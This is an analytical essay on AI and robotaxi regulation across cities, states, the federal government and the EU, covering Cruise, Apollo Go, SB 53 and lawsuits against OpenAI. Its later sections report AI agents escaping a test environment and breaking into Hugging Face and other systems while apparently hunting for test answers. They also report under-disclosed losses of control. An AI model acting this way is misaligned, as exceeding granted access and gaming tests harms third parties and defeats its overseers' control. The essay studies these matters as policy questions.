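Each argument could be right about a different kind of company. A bank that could lose its licence may wait, while a one-person company with few assets goes ahead. Total adoption could then fall while the share of careless adopters rises, so the number of adopters would be a poor measure of risk.

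### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how a subsidy and the risk of a ban interact. A company that cares only about its own expected profit adopts a product when

(1 − p)V + pR > (1 − s)C

Here p is the chance of a ban, V is the product's value to the company without a ban, R is the value left after a ban, C is the cost of adoption and s is the share of C that a subsidy covers.

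Suppose V is 120, R is 20 and C is 100. The left side is 120 − 100p. Without a subsidy, the company adopts as long as the risk of a ban is below 20 percent. If a district pays 40 percent of the cost, the company pays 60 and tolerates a risk of up to 60 percent. If a ban were certain, the company would break even with an 80 percent subsidy.

If the risk of a ban is 40 percent, the company with the 40 percent subsidy pays 60 for a product with an expected value of 80. But the product costs 100, so the company and the district together lose 20 on average. The district may still think the subsidy is worthwhile if it expects other local businesses to benefit.

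The inequality does not include harm to third parties. If the product leaks customers' data or blocks an ambulance, the company's decision stays the same unless someone makes the company pay. If a court made it pay for an expected harm of 30 whenever the product stayed in use, V would fall to 90, and the company would never adopt without a subsidy. With the 40 percent subsidy, it would still adopt at a ban risk of up to 43 percent.

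The inequality also leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the company will learn within a year whether the ban is coming, and waiting reduces V from 120 to 110. Without a subsidy, adopting now brings an average profit of 20 − 100p. Waiting brings 10(1 − p), because the company spends nothing if the ban comes. Adopting now is better only if the risk of a ban is below 11 percent.

| Subsidy | Can the company wait? | It adopts now if the ban risk is below |
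|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20% |
| 40% | No | 60% |
| None | Yes | 11% |
| 40%, still on offer next year | Yes | 20% |
| 40%, this year only | Yes | 56% |

The subsidy's deadline therefore matters a great deal. The company can wait for the legal question to be settled if the money will still be available next year, but if the offer is about to expire, it has to take the legal risk to get the money. A district that wants quick results has a reason to set a deadline.

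The assumption in these calculations that a subsidy doesn't affect the risk of a ban is doubtful. A company may reasonably think that a district that paid for a product will defend it in Beijing. The subsidy would then lower both the cost of adoption and the apparent risk of a ban.

### San Francisco in 2023

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) in San Francisco are a real case for testing these arguments. Here the state of California is the higher authority and the city is the lower one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. The city can object to either decision but cannot block it.

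In December 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could already do so in part of the city at night. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, made a similar request that month.

The city protested Cruise's request to expand its service. It wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let fleets grow only in steps. Between late May and the end of December 2022, callers to the emergency number had reported 92 separate unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's, according to CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023). The CPUC's staff decided that the city's filing was not a proper protest, because a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections.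 They treated it as a comment, alongside 39 letters supporting Cruise from business groups, organisations of blind people and others.

By August the city had more evidence. San Francisco (2023) counted almost 600 incidents on its streets between June 2022 and June 2023, and its fire department had filed 55 written reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. The cars had blocked fire stations, run over hoses and driven into emergency scenes. Waymo testified that it took 10 minutes on average to retrieve a stuck car, and the fire chief pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

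On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved both requests by three votes to one (Mission Local, 2023). Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted the companies to first explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted yes but acknowledged in a CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. Within a week the city asked the CPUC to suspend its decision (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023).

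Cruise's expansion did not last long. After one of its cars collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. Then, at about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

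The next day a Cruise employee told the CPUC about the collision but left out the dragging. The CPUC did not get the full video until 19 October. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

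The companies behaved much as the first argument predicts. The state had given them permission, the city objected but could not stop them, and neither company waited. The fine was trivial for a company of that size, so only the possible loss of its permits gave it a serious financial reason for caution.

But the crash is weaker evidence against the August decision than it looks. Before the vote, Cruise could carry passengers without a driver anywhere in the city at any hour, as long as it did not charge them. Even without the vote, the same car could legally have been at the same corner that evening. The right to charge fares gave Cruise a reason to run more cars, but the DMV had since asked it to run fewer.

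### What the city's objections were worth

The city had information that the state could not have collected on its own. The CPUC did not require companies to report when their cars blocked traffic or got in firefighters' way, or even to count these incidents. The city got its reports from people who had to deal with the cars, such as firefighters, bus drivers and emergency dispatchers.

These reports reached the city by chance, and the city did not know how many miles the cars had driven, so nobody could calculate a rate or compare it with that of human drivers. The city's objections also did not predict the failure that ended Cruise's service. On 2 October a car moved when it should have stayed still, but the city had mainly complained about cars stopping unnecessarily.

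Regulators later accepted much of what the city had said. In April 2026 the California DMV adopted new rules, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and report cars that get stuck. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

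The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, came to a similar view. In a letter of 8 July 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), it told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cases of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances or failing to respond to flares and traffic cones. Fire chiefs in San Francisco had described the same problems three years earlier.

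The CPUC had this information when it voted, because the fire chief had presented it three days before at a meeting that at least four commissioners attended. It carried little weight in the approval procedure because staff had to check Cruise's application against requirements the CPUC had written in 2020, before driverless taxis were common. A local objection is of limited use if the higher authority can consider it only by starting a new rule-making process.

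### Wuhan in 2026

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had its largest fully driverless operation in China in Wuhan, where it covered 3,000 square kilometres. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars began stopping in the middle of the road. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that about 80 to 100 stopped, many of them on the city's ring roads. Other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and the emergency buttons in the cars were little help. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu records at least 100 affected vehicles and a police statement that nobody was injured.

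The police blamed a system failure. News reports said more specifically that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's computers and followed a safety rule to stop where they were. That rule makes sense for a single car, but it creates a new danger when a hundred cars follow it at once on fast roads. A trial with ten cars would probably never reveal this danger. San Francisco had asked for fleets to grow in steps for much the same reason.

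Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day, and Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi permits nationwide. They began issuing permits again in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). The freeze also affected companies not involved in the accident. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta, a competitor, received a test licence in Shenzhen only after the freeze ended. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (ifeng, 2026). *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that it kept mostly to quieter suburban roads.

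| | San Francisco (Cruise) | Wuhan (Apollo Go) |
|---|---|---|
| Known official objections beforehand | Detailed filings by the city | None |
| Accident | One pedestrian run over and dragged, October 2023 | About 80 to 100 cars stopped in traffic, March 2026 |
| Time until the service stopped | 22 days | 1 day |
| Effect on other companies | Waymo kept its permits | National freeze on new permits |
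| Public account of the cause | Detailed state documents | None from Baidu by early September |

Wuhan reacted faster, but a hundred stranded cars are much easier to notice than a few seconds missing from a video. California's response was more precise because the DMV could punish one company without penalizing its competitor.

Wuhan shows that a large and fragile deployment can happen when nobody in government objects. It is a comparison rather than a case of contradictory signals, since no central warning against robotaxis there is known from before the accident. If San Francisco had supported Cruise in 2023, the same cars would have been on the streets, and the state would have had fewer reports about them.

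A new national standard may help more than the freeze did. A draft completed in June 2026 would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection safely without passing the problem to remote staff. But by early September Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily, so other cities that host its cars had to rely on the company or on what officials told them privately.

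### California after Cruise

San Francisco's position changed twice. In 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. After Waymo cars helped cause gridlock during a power cut that December and again on 4 July 2026, he wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for stricter rules. His letter said the controls that let emergency crews move a car by hand had reportedly not worked as designed on 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

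A city legislator also proposed fines for companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews, according to *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Lurie stood beside Congressman Kevin Mullin as Mullin proposed federal standards on the same problem, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported. City, state and federal officials were now making similar demands of the companies.

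On 11 November a DMV ban on Waymo took effect on every freeway in California. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) describes the events that led to the ban. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier. It stopped them in May after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

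Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets too. Cruise had similarly stopped its driverless cars nationwide in October 2023, two days after California suspended it. Both pauses seem to fit the strictest-rule argument, but neither company necessarily acted out of legal caution. Waymo said it was reviewing how its cars performed on freeways elsewhere, and a fault that sends a car into a construction zone in California may well do the same in Arizona. Waymo may have treated the ban mainly as evidence that its software had a problem.

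A ban imposed for a purely local reason would distinguish between the two explanations. If California had closed its freeways to robotaxis because of a dispute over road taxes, Waymo would have had no reason to stop elsewhere unless it feared that other states would copy the rule.

A week after the ban took effect, San Diego transport officials who wanted more caution were still asking for more local control over driverless cars, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

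### AI products held back from the EU

Companies have usually treated the EU differently from California. When they were unsure whether a product complied with European law, they released it elsewhere and made Europeans wait:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to some 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data protection authority.
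- Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after the same authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025.
- Apple began releasing its AI features in October 2024 but kept them off iPhones in the EU for about five months. It blamed a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU at the end of February 2025.

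These delays support the second argument's claim that companies wait, but not its claim that they follow the strictest rule everywhere. A company can switch a chatbot off in one region at little cost, and users elsewhere notice no difference. Companies are more likely to apply one region's rule everywhere when separate versions would be expensive, or when the rule leads to the discovery of a fault that all versions share.

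Most of these delays also had little to do with contradictory signals. The companies were unsure how regulators would apply EU law, and in several cases they were dealing with a single national authority. Their explanations may also be self-serving, because a company that blames a law for a delay often wants legislators to weaken it. A feature might have been late anyway, for example because it did not yet work well in German or Polish.

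Holding back a product can also restrict developers while leaving any risk to consumers in place. In September 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using the versions that process images, but still let Europeans use products that others had built with those versions.

In a randomised survey experiment published in 2022, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues showed more than a thousand American managers information about possible AI regulations. Compared with managers who had not seen it, these managers gave more weight to safety, privacy and discrimination but were less willing to adopt AI. They also planned to spend more on AI strategy and less on software and staff training.

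This supports the waiting argument and suggests that managers who adopt may be more careful. But the study measured only intentions, and the managers read about regulation without a competing subsidy. A closer test of contradictory signals would show some managers a warning, some a grant offer and some both, then ask how much they would spend on precautions. It could also vary the grant deadline, as the table above suggests.

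### Development and internal testing

Slowing deployment to users does not necessarily slow development. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, the company lost its permit for driverless tests but kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. The November 2026 order likewise stopped Waymo's driverless tests on freeways as well as its rides. The DMV could stop these tests because they took place on roads the state controls.

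Unlike a self-driving car, a language model can be developed without access to public roads. While a company waits for permission to offer a model in one country, it can keep training the model and its employees can keep using it. Europeans waited almost three months for Sora, but OpenAI could keep improving it during that time. The AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions.

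Robotaxis are an imperfect guide to frontier models, because a robotaxi that stays in the garage is no danger to anyone, whereas AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems during their developers' own tests. Delaying release might give the developer time to fix such behaviour, or might just give employees more months with a powerful model that few outsiders have examined. Local subsidies and sales bans have little influence on which of these happens, because they apply to the companies that offer or use the finished product.

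## Whether safety rules can be enforced when governments disagree

To enforce a safety rule, a government must be able to make unwilling companies comply. This requires a valid rule, a body with the power to apply it, access to information about what the company does, a penalty that matters to the company, and an expectation that the rule will last. A company can escape the rule if any one of these conditions fails, and disagreement between levels of government can weaken all five.

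| Condition | How disagreement can weaken it |
|---|---|
| A valid rule | The centre asks a court to strike down a local law, as the Justice Department did with Colorado's 2024 act |
| A body with power | A lower authority does not appoint one, as in much of the EU |
| Information | A local government that promoted a product has little wish to report its accidents |
| A sanction that matters | A subsidy outweighs a warning that carries no penalty |
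| An expectation that the rule will last | Companies put off compliance because the centre may displace or postpone the rule |

In the United States, what is most in doubt is whether safety rules are legally valid and whether they will last. A federal appeals court is considering xAI's challenge to California's law on training data. Open Markets Institute (2026), an anti-monopoly group that supports the state in the case, describes it as one of the first appellate tests of whether states may require transparency from AI developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues in part that facts about its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. That argument is weaker against a safety law that, like California's, lets developers black out trade secrets. xAI's free-speech argument is a bigger threat to such a law.

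Doubts about whether a state law will last can weaken compliance even if no one challenges the law in court. A developer that expects Congress to override the law within a year or two has little reason to hire people to comply with it.

### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which it then amended to resemble SB 53.

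| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

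Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. Illinois's law has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline, and also requires an independent audit of whether the developer follows its plan.

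None of this sets a standard for how safe a model must be. SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer's plan must cover, but the developer decides what to promise. A company can make compliance easier by promising less, but its plan is public, so customers and journalists can criticise it if it is weak.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's agents could escape its control many times, and even break into other companies' computers, without the company having to report it to California.

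The penalties are small for the companies concerned. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 40 minutes. Several violations would cost more, but a company that saves a few weeks by skipping a precaution could still gain more than it pays in fines.

New York's legislature approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million and signed the act about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. Technology companies had been lobbying against the bill for months and would have wanted lower fines in any case, so the timing alone does not show that federal pressure led to the reduction.

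### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines.

The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own safety plan. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group read the plan as requiring extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating. OpenAI had released the model without them. It read the plan as requiring them only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and other frontier safety laws.

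California is not known to have brought a case over the release. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, so the group could not sue OpenAI itself. Four of the five conditions held reasonably well, although the penalty was small. The problem was the fifth, what the rule required, because OpenAI had written the text it was accused of breaking. A company has a reason to leave such a text vague, and a state that wants to prevent this would have to set some requirements itself.

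### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they had been given. The agents got into five customer datasets.

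Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own.

State officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). All 15 attorneys general were Republicans (Whitford, *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). They ordered the company to preserve its records and said it may have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

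Alabama, a member of the coalition, went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The state relied on its ordinary consumer protection law. Attorney General Steve Marshall said states had to protect consumers while leaving room for innovation, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026). California announced its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

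### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

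The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

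The alleged gap between 80 and 27 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that visited a forbidden website and one that broke into a hospital's records could each count as one loss of control. If most of the undisclosed incidents were like the first, OpenAI may have left them out as trivial. But the state could not check this without the details, which it says OpenAI refused to provide.

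The obstruction claim rests mainly on the alleged refusal. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that its subpoenas produced some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. The figure of 80 supports OpenAI to some extent, since the company supplied it.

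The lawsuit came 47 days after the September subpoena, which is a short time for a dispute over documents. But suing is also a way to get documents, because a judge can order a defendant to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. Bonta may therefore have sued partly to improve access to information, the weakest of the five conditions.

OpenAI's main public answer is that the state has singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents at other companies support his claim about other labs. They are a good reason to investigate those companies too, but a weak defence against the claim that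 OpenAI's own testing was careless.

### General law instead of SB 53

The front page of the complaint cites two general statutes rather than SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Lawyers have used this doctrine against blocked roads, polluted rivers and, more recently, harmful products.

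Bonta had good reasons to prefer general law. He would not have to show that the July attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, or that it broke an ambiguous promise in a safety plan. General law also offers stronger remedies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices.

The Unfair Competition Law allows fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But a court may count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, counting each misleading communication separately.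 OpenAI has made its safety promises to a very large number of users, so counting this way could produce a much larger total.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017 California's courts held paint makers responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend the doctrine to a company that sold opioids. OpenAI could argue that the attack harmed one company and is over. The state replies that similar tests continue and could hit anything connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) lists power grids, hospitals and banks among the systems the state fears for.

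The law a lawsuit relies on also matters if Congress acts. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced most of SB 53, but its savings clause preserved general laws that do not target AI developers. A lawsuit based on unfair competition and nuisance could therefore have continued.

Part of the case against OpenAI might not have survived, however. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. The Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce its training-data law this way, because that law has no enforcement provision. If Congress overrode the other law, a claim based on it would probably fail too, but claims that OpenAI deceived people or endangered the public would stand.

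A court order could raise the same problem. If a judge ordered OpenAI to report every escape to the state, the company could argue that the order amounted to a state reporting duty. In 2008 the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices, holding that ordinary injury claims can impose state "requirements" that federal law displaces. How much a judge could order would then depend on the wording of the savings clause.

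General law is also a poor substitute for SB 53 in preventing harm, because it comes into play after a company has deceived or endangered someone and does not tell an honest developer what to do beforehand. It also depends partly on SB 53, because the safety plans that companies must publish give the state promises to test their conduct against. Unless a federal law required similar plans, displacing SB 53 would deprive the attorney general of useful evidence even if his own lawsuit survived.

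California can also put pressure on OpenAI in other ways. Bonta's office investigated the company's restructuring plan for more than a year and, in October 2025, won safety concessions and a commitment to stay in the state, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office is also building an AI oversight programme with its own experts, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Few other states have an AI company this large or the staff to examine one.

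### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. The state's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

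The complaint has ten counts. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraud and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A fine that would barely affect a large company could matter a good deal to one person, though Florida would have to prove that Altman was himself responsible.

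Florida's lawsuit concerns the dangers of a product that people use, while California's mainly concerns those of experimental models that OpenAI had not released. Two of Florida's counts rely on product liability, which would be hard to apply to a model nobody had bought. But both states use consumer protection and nuisance law, and neither needed a law on AI to sue.

MultiState found that bills on frontier models had stalled or changed after federal pressure in some Republican states, including Florida. Florida's attorney general could still sue OpenAI, because the federal campaign has targeted laws written for AI and left untouched the general laws that state attorneys general of both parties have used for decades.

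Other states also took legal action against OpenAI over the summer and autumn. On 12 June, New York served the company with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Boone reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by the time California sued.

No federal response to California's lawsuit is publicly known. The Justice Department could ask to join on OpenAI's side, as it joined xAI in Colorado, but the equal-protection argument it used there does not obviously apply to a hacking case. An interstate commerce argument would also be awkward, since California is regulating a company based in San Francisco. The administration would have to explain, too, why a state should not act against a company whose agents broke into another American company.

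The White House has been more interested in a bargain with Congress. On the day of the 42-state subpoena, it was negotiating limits on state AI laws in exchange for support for a bill on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Bonta opposes giving Congress sole authority because it has been gridlocked on data protection and AI, The Standard reported. OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive federal bill, according to Barmann.

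### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission may soon investigate the same events. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as this month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

The Commission's sanction would matter more than California's statutory fines. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 390 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The rule is also likely to last, since the July 2026 omnibus left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It is less certain whether the rule covers these events.

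Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to the July attack, The Next Web reported in October. They point to the Act's exemption for research, since the attack involved experimental models in OpenAI's own tests. On this reading, the Act would apply only once OpenAI released those models or put them to use.

The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition is a poor fit for agents that escaped and spent two and a half days inside another company's computers. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks to society that may come from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. OpenAI already sells such models in Europe, so the Commission could ask whether a company that loses control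 of its tests is managing those risks, without claiming that the experimental models were on the market.

If the exemption is broad, developers can avoid scrutiny of their most dangerous work by doing it before release. If it is narrow, a university laboratory may have to worry about the Act each time it tests a model, which legislators wanted to prevent. This problem does not arise in California's complaint because neither of its two statutes exempts research.

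### A backup or a reason to wait

OpenAI is unlikely to escape scrutiny if one authority loses interest, because many others are involved. If California settles for a promise, Florida can continue, and the Commission can act without either state's permission. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) took Alabama's investigation as a sign that states were taking the lead. Having several enforcers also protects against political change, since a president or governor who wants to help a company can stop only some of them.

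The opposite worry is that each authority will leave the work to the others. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, after a 1985 paper by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann. Suppose each of n regulators gains b if anyone stops a dangerous practice, and pays a cost c, smaller than b, if it acts itself. A regulator that acts gets b − c. One that waits gets b, unless all the others wait too. If each regulator waits with probability q, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

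c = b × q<sup>n−1</sup>

The probability that all of them wait is (c/b)<sup>n/(n−1)</sup>. If the burden of acting is half the benefit, two regulators both wait 25 percent of the time. The figure rises to 42 percent with five regulators and 49 percent with 42 regulators. A single regulator would always act, because nobody else could.

The model assumes that a regulator does not care who acts. But most American attorneys general are elected, and suing a famous company brings them attention. Florida used the words "first-in-the-nation" in the title of its announcement. If the publicity is worth more to attorneys general than the lawsuit costs, they have reason to act even when others would have, and the dilemma disappears. In 2026, three attorneys general, two Republicans and a Democrat, took separate action against OpenAI within six months, which fits this explanation better than it fits waiting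 for others to act. The Commission's officials do not run for election, so the model may describe them better.

Officials competing for attention have more reason to start cases than to finish them, because starting one earns more publicity. OpenAI must answer all these authorities, but three weeks after California sued, no court was known to have ordered the company to change how it tests its models. An ambitious attorney general is also more likely to pursue a famous company than a smaller developer with worse safeguards.

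Cooperation reduces the cost of an investigation, but states may again have to wait for another state to act. The Innovation Attorney explains in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that one lead attorney general serves a single subpoena and shares the evidence with the others. This lets small states that could never examine an AI company alone take part. However, if the lead state moves slowly or accepts a poor answer, the others have no evidence of their own. States can back one another up only if some keep investigating separately, as Florida and Alabama did.

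The law can also require state enforcers to wait, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have done whenever the US attorney general pursued the same violations. Developers would not have had to answer twice for the same conduct, but a federal official who disliked a state's case could have halted it by filing a weaker one.

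## Arguments for one rule-maker and for several

Having many authorities pursue OpenAI is useful if some of them are slow or weak, but it wastes effort if one capable regulator could do the job alone. The debate over who should write the rules is similar. Most Americans in this debate treat it as a choice between the federal government and the states, although the arguments on each side fit some uses of AI much better than others.

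### The case for central rules

The case for a single central rule-maker has three premises:

1. A frontier model can harm people far from the place that regulates it, so a state or city will consider only part of the harm.
2. Only a central government has both classified information about threats and enough experts to test models.
3. Many differing rules cost companies more than they protect anyone.

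The first two premises are good reasons for the centre to make rules, but not for stopping lower authorities from making them too. A federal test of a model's hacking abilities is just as useful when Illinois also requires an audit. The case for removing state law therefore depends mainly on the third premise.

One objection to the first premise is that harm from such a model doesn't stop at the national border either. The federal government is no more accountable to a hospital in Kenya than California is to one in Ohio. But a central government can negotiate with other countries and control exports. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that in practice the company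 had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock also sees the episode as a warning, because officials relied on powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

The second premise is that the federal government has more capacity to oversee AI developers than the states do. The administration has put the National Security Agency in charge of its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. CSIS notes that a centre in the Commerce Department has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, and developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences.

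Expertise helps little if officials don't want to use it, and Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock replies that a federal statute would still be in place when a more willing government, or a frightened one, needed it. That is a good reason to build federal capacity now, but not to remove state laws in the meantime.

### Estimates of what the rules cost

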